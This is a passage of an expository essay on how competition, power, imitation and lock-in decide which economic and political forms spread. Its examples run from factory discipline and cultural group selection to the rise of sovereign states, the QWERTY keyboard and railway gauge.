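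In "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that factories won because they gave owners control over how long and how hard people worked. He counted a method as technically superior only if it got more output from the same inputs, including effort. A factory owner could therefore undersell cottage weavers by making people work longer and harder, without using a better method. Marglin thought the fine division of labour had served a similar purpose under the older system, because a worker who knew only one step in making a pin couldn't sell pins without the merchant.

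David Landes, an economic historian, replied in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986) that Marglin had misread the history. Dividing the work let employers hire cheaper, less skilled people for the simple steps, and merchants supplied knowledge of markets that most workers lacked. Landes thought that factories replaced cottage industry because of powered machinery, and that bringing workers under one roof had given little advantage before the machines arrived.

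In *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) agreed with Marglin that discipline worked mainly by increasing effort, but denied that it left workers worse off. "Workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder," he wrote. He argued that they disliked the rules but accepted them for the pay.

These accounts make different predictions, and the evidence in the chapter bears on several of them:

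| Prediction | Marglin | Landes | Clark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beat home work even with hand tools | Yes | No | No | Mostly no: they failed in handloom weaving and hand knitting |
| Factory hands do more work with the same technique | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, about a third more |
| Employers pay more for each piece | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, about 17% more |

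The figure for effort comes from pay. In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 60% more a week than independent workers using the same technique, and 17% more per piece. This implies that they produced about 37% more a week (1.6 ÷ 1.17), which the UC Davis chapter rounds to a third.

Factory discipline was profitable only where machinery was expensive. Suppose an independent weaver earns 10 shillings a week for 100 pieces, while a factory weaver earns 16 shillings for 137. Suppose also that a loom costs 5.6 shillings a week in either place, or 35% of the factory wage, which is the chapter's ratio for power weaving in 1840. Then 100 pieces cost 15.6 shillings in the workshop and 15.8 in the factory. Shorter opening hours and smaller stocks of half-finished goods would save the factory about 3% of its wages, just enough to make it cheaper than the workshop. The chapter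 estimates a larger advantage, enough for a mill to pay up to 25% more per piece. If the loom cost only 1.6 shillings a week, 100 pieces would cost nearly 13 shillings in the factory and 11.6 in the workshop, so the factory would clearly lose.

Potteries help to separate the need for effort from the need for coordination as explanations of factory discipline. They are evidence against the common view that factories needed discipline because one absent worker would hold up everybody else. At least 20 separate groups of workers handled a simple piece in a Victorian pottery, so the cost of poor timing, relative to wages, was at least as high as in a weaving mill. But potters used little machinery, and they came and went much as they liked into the twentieth century.

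Sheffield's cutlery grinders are a problem for Clark's argument. They rented steam-powered wheels for about a third of their net wage, a burden similar to the cost of a loom for a weaver, and kept their own hours until at least the 1890s. Weavers might have been able to do the same. Clark's explanation is that people lacked the self-control to work as hard without supervision, because starting five minutes late never makes a noticeable difference to the week's pay. The chapter describes this as speculation.

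### How freely workers accepted the factory

The 60% premium is good evidence that factory workers gave up something they valued and were paid for it. In 1838 the parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills, so a worker who disliked one could try another. But the premium is measured against what independent workers earned at the time, and the mills had helped drive down those earnings in weaving. A weaver who entered a mill in 1835 may have been better off than his neighbour at the handloom but worse off than his father had been.

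Many early factory workers were also in no position to bargain. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, reports that the first English cotton mills employed mostly children, because adults new to factory work were relatively unproductive there. Until 1875, adults who signed a contract could go to prison for leaving early, because the law of master and servant made a worker's breach of contract a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found that prosecutions rose when textiles, iron and coal were booming, when workers could most easily have found better offers. After Parliament abolished the penalties, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers.

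This evidence supports Marglin's emphasis on power more than his history of the factory. Employers did use the law to hold workers, but they did not always want factories. *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade* (St John 2025) describes employers in British shoemaking as reluctant to gather workers under one roof. From the 1870s, as machinery spread, the union pressed them to do so. Employers then had limited success in getting more effort from workers.

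### Small workshops as rivals to mass production

Even if machinery made factories likely, it did not have to lead to huge plants turning out identical goods. Sabel and Zeitlin (1985) argued in *Historical Alternatives to Mass Production* that nineteenth-century Europe and America had a workable alternative to mass production, which used specialised machines and less skilled labour to make one standard product. In districts such as Lyon, which made silk, and Solingen, which made cutlery, small firms used skilled workers and adaptable machines to make a changing range of goods. Local institutions trained apprentices, provided services that no small firm could afford, and discouraged firms from competing by cutting wages.

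These districts adopted new technology and lasted for generations, so they were more than leftovers from the age of handicraft. Sabel and Zeitlin attributed the later dominance of mass production largely to politics and the way markets developed. *World of Possibilities* (1997), which they edited, collects further cases from across the industrial West, some from well into the twentieth century.

The main criticism is that the two systems are hard to tell apart in practice. Karel Williams and colleagues (1987), reviewing a related book by Michael Piore and Sabel, argued that the distinction gave no clear way to classify real industries, and that large assembly plants could also make many different models. The two systems are also hard to compare. A Lyon workshop weaving patterned silk had different customers from a mill making plain calico, so its survival doesn't show that it could have clothed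 the country as cheaply. A fair test would need both systems to make similar goods for the same buyers, with comparable access to credit.

Sabel and Zeitlin seem right that the outcome was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Their stronger claim, that politics decided it, would need evidence that flexible firms lost ground where governments and lenders favoured large plants, but not elsewhere. Lock-in might have produced the same result without a large difference in cost.

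### Where selection explains the change

Selection explains the spread of farming in Europe better than its beginning in Anatolia. In Europe, incoming farmers and their descendants largely replaced the foragers. In Anatolia, foraging families took up farming themselves, for reasons that are still uncertain.

The factory's spread involved more deliberate change. In 1795, Henry Houldsworth's hand spinners in Manchester chose their own hours, but by 1816 he enforced a strict 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland. He kept his business and changed his method, which is closer to Van Parijs's reinforcement than to the survival of some firms over others. If discipline lowered costs as much as Clark believes, competition would have made the old hours costly for a mill-owner to keep. As with the power loom, only records of individual firms could show how many mills closed instead of changing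 their rules.

Power matters in both cases, partly because it changes which forms are fit. An employer who could have a runaway worker jailed could keep workers under harsher rules than one who had to persuade people to stay. After 1875, mills with low costs still had an advantage over their competitors, but harsh rules had become more expensive.

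## Competition between societies and states

In 1875, Parliament stopped the jailing of workers for breaking their contracts, and this changed which mills could compete. Rules of this kind apply to whole societies, and societies also compete, by conquering their neighbours, taking in their migrants and copying their customs. Cultural group selection is the spread of norms or institutions because the groups that hold them outlast, absorb or are copied by other groups. A rule can spread this way even if it burdens the people who follow it.

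### How a group's customs spread

Selection between groups requires groups that differ. One village might expect every household to give ten days a year to repairing the irrigation channels, while the next leaves the work to volunteers. The difference has to last even as people marry and move between the villages. Group selection in animals usually fails because a few migrants in each generation are enough to make neighbouring groups genetically alike. Differences in custom survive migration better because newcomers tend to learn the local ways and face punishment if they don't.

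The difference also has to affect what happens to the groups. A village with sound channels may grow and found new villages that keep the same rule. A village with broken ones may survive by copying its neighbour, or it may dissolve, and its families may scatter among relatives elsewhere and adopt the local customs.

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, roughly quadrupled their territory in the nineteenth century, mostly by taking land from the neighbouring Dinka. In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), Raymond Kelly traced this expansion to marriage payments. Nuer families had to hand over more cattle than Dinka families did, which gave them a reason to seize grazing land. The payments also bound more distant relatives together, which helped the Nuer raise larger war parties. Many Dinka stayed on the conquered land and became Nuer, so Nuer customs spread much further than Nuer ancestry,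 whereas in most of Europe farming and farmers' ancestry had spread together.

### A norm that loses in every village and still gains

One can apply the Price equation to groups, and then again to the members of each group. Let $z$ be 1 for a household that follows a norm and 0 for one that does not, and let $w$ be the household's growth factor. Group $g$ has the averages $z_g$ and $w_g$. If new households keep the habits of the old ones, then

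$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_g, z_g)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, z)\right]}{\bar w}.$$

The first part is selection between groups. The second is selection inside them, averaged over all the groups in proportion to their size.

Suppose two villages have 100 households each. Repairing the channels helps everybody in the village, so a household that does no repairs has a growth factor of $1 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the share of households that follow the norm of making repairs. The growth factor of a household that follows the norm is 0.1 lower.

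| Village | Followers | Others | Followers next period | Others next period | Share following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 80 | 20 | 104 | 28 | 80% → 78.8% |
| Lower | 20 | 80 | 20 | 88 | 20% → 18.5% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 124 | 116 | 50% → 51.7% |

The norm's share falls within each village but rises overall, because the village where the norm is common grows faster. Selection between the villages raises the overall share by 3.0 percentage points, while selection within them lowers it by 1.3.

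The gain doesn't last. If the villages carry on like this, the norm peaks at about 59% in the eighth period and then declines towards zero, since nothing stops the erosion inside the upper village. Punishment can stop it. If each village fines shirkers exactly what they save, followers and shirkers in the same village grow equally fast, so the norm holds its share there and gains 3.9 points overall. (Somebody has to collect the fines, which is also a cost, though a small one where few people shirk.)

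Punishment can also make a norm self-sustaining once it is common, just as a merchant does best to use the contract most other merchants use. Two villages may then settle on different stable norms, and the village with the better norm may grow or attract imitators. Selection between groups then does not have to overcome selection within them, so it could matter more for culture than for genes.

### How fast groups died out in New Guinea

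The speed of the process depends partly on how often groups die out. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated extinction rates from anthropologists' records of warfare between small societies in New Guinea before colonial governments suppressed it. Five regions had good enough records: those of the Mae Enga, the Maring, the Mendi, the Fore and Usurufa, and the Tor. Depending on the region, between about 2% and 31% of groups died out in a 25-year generation. These rates are based on small counts, in some cases a single extinction.

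A defeated group usually broke up, and the survivors took refuge with relatives and friends in other groups, so extinction seldom meant that everybody died. The group's customs still disappear if the refugees adopt those of their hosts.

Soltis and his co-authors estimated from these rates that a norm that benefits the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread. The formula for the odds gives a similar answer. If 15% of the groups without a norm died out each generation, and none of the groups with it did, the norm would go from 10% to 90% of groups in about 27 generations, or roughly 680 years. This assumption is generous because it attributes every extinction to the lack of one norm, when many other customs and luck also affect whether a group survives.

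Group extinction is too slow to explain a change that took a century, though it could have contributed to the rise of large societies over several thousand years. Its slowness is also a reason not to assume that a society's customs are good for it, because most customs have probably not existed long enough for group extinction to eliminate the harmful ones.

Customs can spread much faster when groups copy each other than when one group dies out and another replaces it. David Boyd's *Life Without Pigs* (2001) describes how the Irakia Awa, another New Guinea people, met to discuss their shortage of pigs and decided to adopt the pig-raising customs of the Fore.

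### Migration and blurred boundaries

How much groups differ depends on how they mix, and critics of cultural group selection have built models in which mixing prevents it. In a model Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman published in 2008, everybody mixes completely in each generation, so lasting differences between groups can't arise. That assumption seems too strong for most human societies, but the model shows how much the theory depends on newcomers adopting local customs.

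Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) measured the differences between neighbouring countries. They used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and attitudes, and found that about 8% of the variation lay between neighbouring countries rather than within them. The comparable figure for genes was about 0.5%. Cultural group selection therefore has more to work with than genetic group selection, though 92% of the variation is still within countries. (Survey answers are also a loose guide to the norms people enforce.)

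The boundaries of a group are often unclear. A trader may belong to a clan, a church and a merchants' guild, each with its own rules and members. If the guild prospers while the clan breaks up, it is hard to say which group was selected.

A further objection, from Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016), is that less successful groups usually adopt only some of the customs of more successful ones. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine parts of a new religion with parts of their old one. The success of the group they copy doesn't explain why they adopt some parts and not others. This is a good reason to follow each custom separately. The objection is weaker where a whole group dissolves, because its members then have to live by their hosts' rules.

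### War and the growth of large societies

War is the most obvious way for one society to eliminate another, and some researchers think that it also made societies bigger. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a simulation in which each polity, or politically independent society, decides every year whether to attack its weakest neighbour. If the attacker has power $F_i$ and its target $F_j$, the chance of success is

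$$P_{ij} = \frac{F_i^{\,a}}{F_i^{\,a} + F_j^{\,a}}.$$

With $a = 2$, an attacker twice as strong as its target wins 80% of the time. Attacks become more likely as the chance of winning rises and less likely as the cost of attacking rises. Polities merge by conquest and later break up, and they stay considerably smaller when war is rare.

In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*, Peter Turchin and colleagues (2013) compared a simulation with the historical record. Their model shows that war could produce large polities, but it does not establish that war did so. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 km across and ran the model from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each farming community can hold burdensome institutions that help large groups cooperate. Communities tend to lose these institutions over time, but polities with more of them win more wars and may impose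 them on the people they conquer. Military technology starts near the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare, and makes war more intense as it spreads outward.

The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states had appeared, measured by how often historical atlases show a state of more than 100,000 square kilometres in each place. That is a close fit for such a simple model. But regions near the steppe also had old farming traditions and busy trade routes, so a model based on farming or trade might predict a similar map. The simulation did not test any rival explanations.

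*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (Turchin et al., 2022) compared rival explanations for why societies become more complex. The team used Seshat, a database of about 370 societies over 10,000 years that records features such as population size and the number of administrative levels. They selected 17 possible causes, including irrigation, religion, class conflict and war, and tested more than 100,000 combinations to see which conditions in one century predicted an increase in social complexity in the next.

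Productive agriculture and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry, together best predicted social complexity. Much of the close fit is unsurprising, because the equations also use a society's own earlier complexity, which changes slowly. The comparison between causes is more informative, and it favours war and farming over explanations in which large states arose mainly to provide public services. However, a cause that archaeologists can date well, such as iron, has an advantage in this comparison over one they can only guess at.

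Researchers have disputed the quality of Seshat's data since 2019, when a team including Turchin used it to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies became large. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the analysis had treated missing evidence as showing that such beliefs were absent, which affected about 61% of the data on these gods. When they handled the gaps differently, the result reversed. Turchin's team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis that supported their original conclusion. Some historians also objected that research assistants had reduced complicated sources to simple codes. Weapons usually leave better traces than beliefs do, so missing evidence is probably less of a problem for the 2022 study, but its records are also thinnest for the earliest centuries.

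### Why leagues of cities lost to sovereign states

Europe had about 200 independent states in 1500 and about 30 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly attributed this change to war. Rulers needed armies to survive and money to pay for them, so they built offices to count, tax and recruit their subjects. They mostly used force where there were few towns, as in Russia, but borrowed money and hired soldiers where merchants were rich, as in Venice. States with both a large population and plenty of capital, such as France and England, could afford the standing armies that war came to require, and other states had to imitate them or lose.

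War explains why governments grew, but not why one kind replaced the others, since several kinds fought wars. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why the sovereign territorial state displaced the city-league and the city-state, both of which were doing well around 1300. The Hansa, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and the North Sea, was a city-league, and Venice and Florence were city-states. Unlike either rival, a sovereign state has a single final authority and exact borders.

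| Form | Single authority inside | Fixed borders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-league (Hansa) | No | No | Towns left it; princes refused to recognise it at the Peace of Westphalia (1648) |
| City-state (Venice) | Weak | Yes | Slow decline, but full recognition until Napoleon |
| Sovereign state (France) | Yes | Yes | Became the standard form |

The leagues and city-states were rich and militarily strong before they lost to states. Around 1450, Venice and its mainland had 60% more revenue than France. Genoa could raise an estimated 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. In 1377 a league of southern German towns defeated the emperor's forces. Spruyt therefore thinks that saying states won because they were better at war begs the question, since it doesn't explain how they became better.

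His answer starts with more efficient rivals eliminating less efficient ones. A king could gradually impose one system of courts, coins, weights and taxes, and could stop towns from leaving the costs of defence to others. The Hansa could do little of this. The Italian city-states conquered their neighbours but ruled them almost as colonies, so people in the subject towns called Venice "the city of three thousand tyrants" and often preferred a foreign invader. Venice held back some industries on the mainland to protect its own. Most Italian states did not standardise weights and measures until the eighteenth century.

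Governments also influenced which institutions survived by choosing which ones to recognize. When England accused Hanseatic towns of piracy and of breaking agreements, the league replied that it had no control over individual towns. It also benefited from leaving its membership unclear. Other governments therefore had little reason to make long-term treaties with it. At Westphalia the princes excluded the league but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities, although each was weaker than the league had been. This kind of recognition depends on how common territorial states are, because the more of them there are, the harder it becomes for other kinds of organization to deal with them.

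The territorial state also replaced its rivals through imitation and defection. German princes copied the administration and law of the territorial states, and reformers in the Italian city-states took Frederick the Great's Prussia and Catherine the Great's Russia as models. Hanseatic towns put themselves under a prince or declared themselves independent. Most of the Hansa's members, including Lübeck, outlived the league.

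Recognition by other states explains how so many tiny principalities survived into the nineteenth century, which war alone can't explain. They had borders and a ruler who could sign agreements for everyone within them, so they fitted the system of states. The argument about efficiency is less secure. The Dutch Republic had no formal sovereign and about as many people as Venice, yet it was a leading power of the seventeenth century. Spruyt replies that Amsterdam ran the country in practice, and that the lack of a central government hurt the Dutch in the end. Both may be true, but there are so few cases that an exception as large as the Dutch Republic still counts against the argument.

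In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), Scott Abramson mapped every independent state in Europe from 1100 to 1790 and found that small states were the rule for longer than most accounts suggest. They continued to thrive during the centuries when new ways of fighting were supposed to have destroyed them, and they clustered where towns had grown. To check that towns led to small states, rather than the reverse, he used variations in climate that had allowed some places to feed more people. He found that growing towns did lead to small independent states, presumably because rich townspeople could pay for their own defence.

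Abramson's evidence is a serious problem for Tilly's account, in which war should have eliminated small states by then. It is less of a problem for Spruyt, since a principality of 20,000 people can be as sovereign as France. The result depends somewhat on counting the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire as independent, which they were in most respects but not all. Many of them disappeared quickly under Napoleon, not gradually over five centuries as steady selection would imply. The Empire had around 300 territories, and the confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39.

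*Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* describes other recent criticisms. Scholars question how important war was compared with economic growth and whether the argument applies outside Europe, and point out that strong states also start wars, so the influence runs both ways. Spruyt notes in *War, trade, and state formation* that the sovereign state defeated its competitors in Europe and was then transplanted globally. In most of the world, therefore, it did not win a long contest with local rivals. Many former colonies have kept their borders partly because other states recognise them, whether or not their governments control the territory.

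### Freedom in the short run and constraint in the long run

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued for military-economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition constrains which social and technical arrangements survive in the long run. A society may adopt an arrangement that makes it weaker or poorer and keep it for decades, but it then risks conquest or decline, or abandons the arrangement under pressure.

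Dafoe offered this as a mechanism for technological determinism, the family of views in which technology shapes society more than the reverse. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill goes with a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill with one of industrial capitalists. Such claims have a poor reputation among historians, who can usually name the people who made each decision about a machine. On Dafoe's account both sides can be right, because they study different scales. A historian of one factory sees engineers and managers making choices, while someone comparing a hundred countries over two centuries sees that most of them ended up with railways, mass schooling and conscript armies.

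Small disadvantages matter more over long periods. If an arrangement lowers a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, its economy will be about 5% smaller after ten years than it would have been, which hardly anyone would notice. After a century it will be 39% smaller. Having more countries also makes it more likely that one will adopt the stronger arrangement, and the others then have to respond.

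From the seventeenth century, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms and most foreign contact. For two hundred years no rival punished them for it, because the sea kept competitors away. Spruyt remarks that such isolation was impossible for a European state, which had competitors on its borders. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within twenty years a new government was building railways and a conscript army on Western lines.

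The thesis therefore applies only to large scales and long periods, to places where competition is strong, and to arrangements that make a real difference to wealth or power. A country can choose its national costume, but it probably can't choose to do without steel. Weakness also doesn't reliably lead to elimination. Abramson's small states were militarily weak but lasted for centuries, and states now hardly ever disappear. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that had ceased to exist since 1816, most of them through violence, but very few of the violent cases came after 1945.

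Competition can still work through fear, as it did in Japan. *Technological change and the international system* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when it was concentrated in a few. Their governments' policies were also connected with worries about foreign rivals. This supports Dafoe's mechanism and implies that it is weaker when one power dominates, which leaves societies more freedom. But the study doesn't address whether a technology, once adopted, forces a country to change its institutions.

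### What competition does to a state's own people

Competition could favour states that treat their people well or badly. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examined this question in "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), where anarchy means the absence of a government above states. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which covers the risks of gradually handing over society's functions to AI, they argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under such pressure, in their words, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

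On their account, a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Suppose a new crop feeds twice as many people, but officials can easily find, measure and tax the harvest. Each family has more to eat at first. If states that tax the crop heavily can then support larger armies and conquer the states that don't, most families may eventually live under heavy taxes. As with the bakeries, the outcome depends on the covariance between fitness and wellbeing, which the crop has changed from positive to negative.

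Military technology can make societies more hierarchical or more equal. *Why we live in hierarchies* reports the view that monarchies tend to rise where weapons favour looters, such as raiders on horseback. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when rulers need a large part of the population to fight. Taxes provide some evidence for this. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. A state that stopped needing its citizens as soldiers or workers would lose this reason to look after them.

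People who can leave also have some power over their rulers. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* presents a model in which rulers provide public goods because workers and capital would otherwise go abroad. This gives citizens less reason to fight for democracy and rulers less reason to resist it, so the model predicts fewer changes in a country's level of democracy when people and money can move easily. The paper finds this pattern in data on countries since the Second World War, using the financial openness of neighbouring countries as a proxy for mobility. That proxy reflects the movement of money better than the movement of people, and a government that competes for investors may do so at the expense of its workers. Still, the flight of the Huguenots from France and of Jews from Antwerp to Amsterdam, both mentioned by Spruyt, suggests that rulers faced the threat of exit long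 before modern finance.

How competition between states affects people depends on what the states compete for. Rulers competing for land that a small army can hold have little reason to care about the people on it, but they have much more reason when they compete for skilled workers. "Anarchy as Architect" seems right that nothing in the process guarantees the outcome that is better for people, but its claim that whatever is effective becomes mandatory is too strong for periods when weak states survive easily.

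### How much choice societies have

Constructivists, who study how social groups shape technology, dispute the idea that there is usually one effective arrangement to converge on. In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue this. In the 1870s, athletic young men prized the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while many women and older riders thought it unusable. Builders tried many designs. Air-filled tyres were sold to reduce vibration, but they caught on only after racing cyclists found that they were also faster. The low safety bicycle won because of what several groups wanted from it, so calling it the "best" design ignores the question of who would ride it. In *Critical Constructivism*, Andrew Feenberg adds a political aim. He studies particular designs and the public controversies over them to show where people could have chosen differently.

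This is convincing for bicycles, whose design had little effect on the power of states. It is harder to show that societies had real alternatives when power was at stake. In *No True Scotland*, the essayist criticalmaas collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths are workable than people assume, though not all. Some differences, however, may reflect constraints rather than choices. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but apparently not on carts, which they had no animals to pull. Societies that had little contact with one another also had more room to differ, as Dafoe's thesis would predict.

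To refute the thesis, constructivists would need societies that faced strong competitors, rejected an arrangement those competitors had adopted, and were no weaker for it several generations later. The small European states come close, since for centuries they relied on money, alliances and recognition instead of large territories and armies.

Another constructivist argument concerns the belief in determinism. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to regard certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and treats this as a problem for democracy. If ministers believe that every serious country must have a certain technology, they will adopt it even when no rival is pressing them, and the resulting uniformity will look just like the product of competition. The two explanations differ on the speed of adoption. Countries should adopt faster when they face more rivals if competition is the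 cause, but at much the same speed with or without rivals if belief is the cause. Over the past two centuries, they apparently have adopted faster when they faced more rivals.

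## Other ways a form can spread

A form can become universal without outperforming its rivals. A government may require it, or managers may copy it because respectable organisations have it. It may be so common that whoever abandoned it first would be worse off, or it may have spread by chance. Each of these can be mistaken for success in competition, because one form ends up everywhere and the others are gone.

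### Pressure to look alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations resemble one another so closely. They thought market competition had once driven organisations to become more bureaucratic, but that the state and the professions had since become the main cause. Managers who try to improve their organisations end up making them more alike, but not necessarily more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell called this convergence institutional isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape".

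DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on. For example, a charity hires an accountant because tax law and its donors demand proper accounts. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who can't tell what works copy an organisation that seems successful, as Japan's reformers did when they studied French courts and the British navy. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who trained at the same schools bring the same ideas of good practice to the hospitals or museums that hire them.

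Alchian also expected firms to copy successful ones, but in his account losses then removed those that had copied badly. A furniture maker has to pay for a useless planning department out of profits, while a city government can usually pay for one out of taxes, so imitation can go much further among city governments before anything stops it.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied such a case. Between 1880 and 1935, many American cities stopped giving jobs to supporters of the winning party and began to hire by examination. A few states, including New York and Massachusetts, required this civil service reform, and cities there adopted it quickly. Where cities could choose, characteristics such as size and share of immigrants helped to predict which ones adopted the reform before about 1915, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve particular problems. Later, these characteristics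 predicted very little. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had come to expect examinations in any properly run city, whatever its problems.

That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. The cities with the most to gain may have adopted the reform by 1915, leaving cities too similar for their differences to predict much about later adoption. Or experience may have made examinations cheap enough to suit any city. To rule out these explanations, one would need to know whether late adopters governed any better afterwards. Coercion also grew stronger later. According to *Diffusion of Civil Service Reform*, most federal programmes that states and cities help to run have required hiring by merit since the Social Security Act of 1935.

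### Lock-in when buyers arrive at random

The merchants kept the worse contract because it was already common, but that example did not explain where the starting shares came from. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how chance could decide which side of a tipping point a market ends up on.

In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and keep whatever they choose. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so its value to the next buyer depends on the numbers $n_A$ and $n_B$ who have already chosen each:

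| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$, $b_S > a_S$, and $r$ and $s$ are positive. At first each type buys its favourite, so each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead, $n_A - n_B$, by one. But S-types switch to A once its lead exceeds $(b_S-a_S)/s$, and R-types switch to B once B's lead exceeds $(a_R-b_R)/r$. After either switch, every buyer chooses the same technology, so its lead can only grow.

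Let $U$ be the lead at which A captures the market and $L$ the lead at which B does. By a standard result about coin-tossing games, A wins with probability $L/(U+L)$. Suppose R-types value A at £9.50 more than B, S-types value B at £4.50 more than A, and each adoption adds £1 to a technology's value. Then $U = 5$ and $L = 10$, so A wins two times out of three. In the other third of cases, everyone ends up with B, although the average buyer would have been £2.50 better off if everyone had bought A. On average, it takes only 50 buyers for one technology to capture the market.

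A small subsidy could change the outcome early on, but it soon becomes too small to matter. Once B has captured the market and another hundred people have bought it, its lead is 110, and even an R-type would need a subsidy of more than £100 to choose A.

If each technology became less valuable as more people adopted it, the two would share the market about equally, and the order in which buyers arrived would make no difference in the long run. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so buyers turn to whichever source has been adopted less. Two technologies can also share the market if the gains from adoption run out early enough. The model leaves out buyers who wait to see what others do, and firms that own a technology and cut its price to gain an early lead. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In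 by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that lock-in can get worse when buyers try to anticipate what later buyers will choose.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent the late 1860s and early 1870s rearranging the keys of his typewriter. Its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, using a keyboard very close to the modern one.

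*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the later success of the QWERTY keyboard layout as an example of lock-in. The layout had little lead at first. Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival typewriters without typebars soon offered a layout with DHIATENSOR in one row, letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard.

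David thought three things followed. An office got more out of a typewriter if typists already knew its keyboard. Each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more useful to everyone else. And typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys. So manufacturers adapted to typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David called this standardisation "on the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a layout that August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932, and their faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

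Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. The Navy had compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 who got extra practice on QWERTY, but its report doesn't show that the two groups were comparable. According to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak apparently helped oversee the study. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists who practised on QWERTY did better than those who retrained on Dvorak, though Dvorak's supporters have complained about the man who ran it.

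Later typing studies found Dvorak faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these figures. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, objects that an advantage of that size would be expected to prevail in ordinary competition, so something must have blocked it. He has a point, but typists may not have lost much. Someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day with a 5% faster keyboard, and would have to spend weeks relearning to type.

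David's history of QWERTY holds up much better in this dispute than his claim that the market made an expensive mistake. Keyboards without typebars didn't need Sholes's arrangement, which prevailed largely because typists had already learned it. Kay also found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873, so the layout suited its first machine and stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

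Railway gauge is a more convincing case of a form winning without performing better. A railway gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects with, as the encyclopedia entry *Path dependence* points out. In British trials in 1845, trains on the Great Western Railway's seven-foot track were faster than trains on narrower track, but Britain had about 1,900 miles of the narrower track and fewer than 300 of the broad. Parliament made the narrower gauge compulsory for most new lines the next year, and the Great Western converted its last broad track in 1892. (Broad track also cost more to build, so its speed doesn't prove that it was the better system overall.)

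### Why norms change more slowly than tools

*Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) argues that institutions improve more slowly than tools because the value of following a rule usually depends on who else follows it. A farmer can try a new plough alone and keep it if it works, but a farmer who is the only one following a new rule for sharing water just gets less water.

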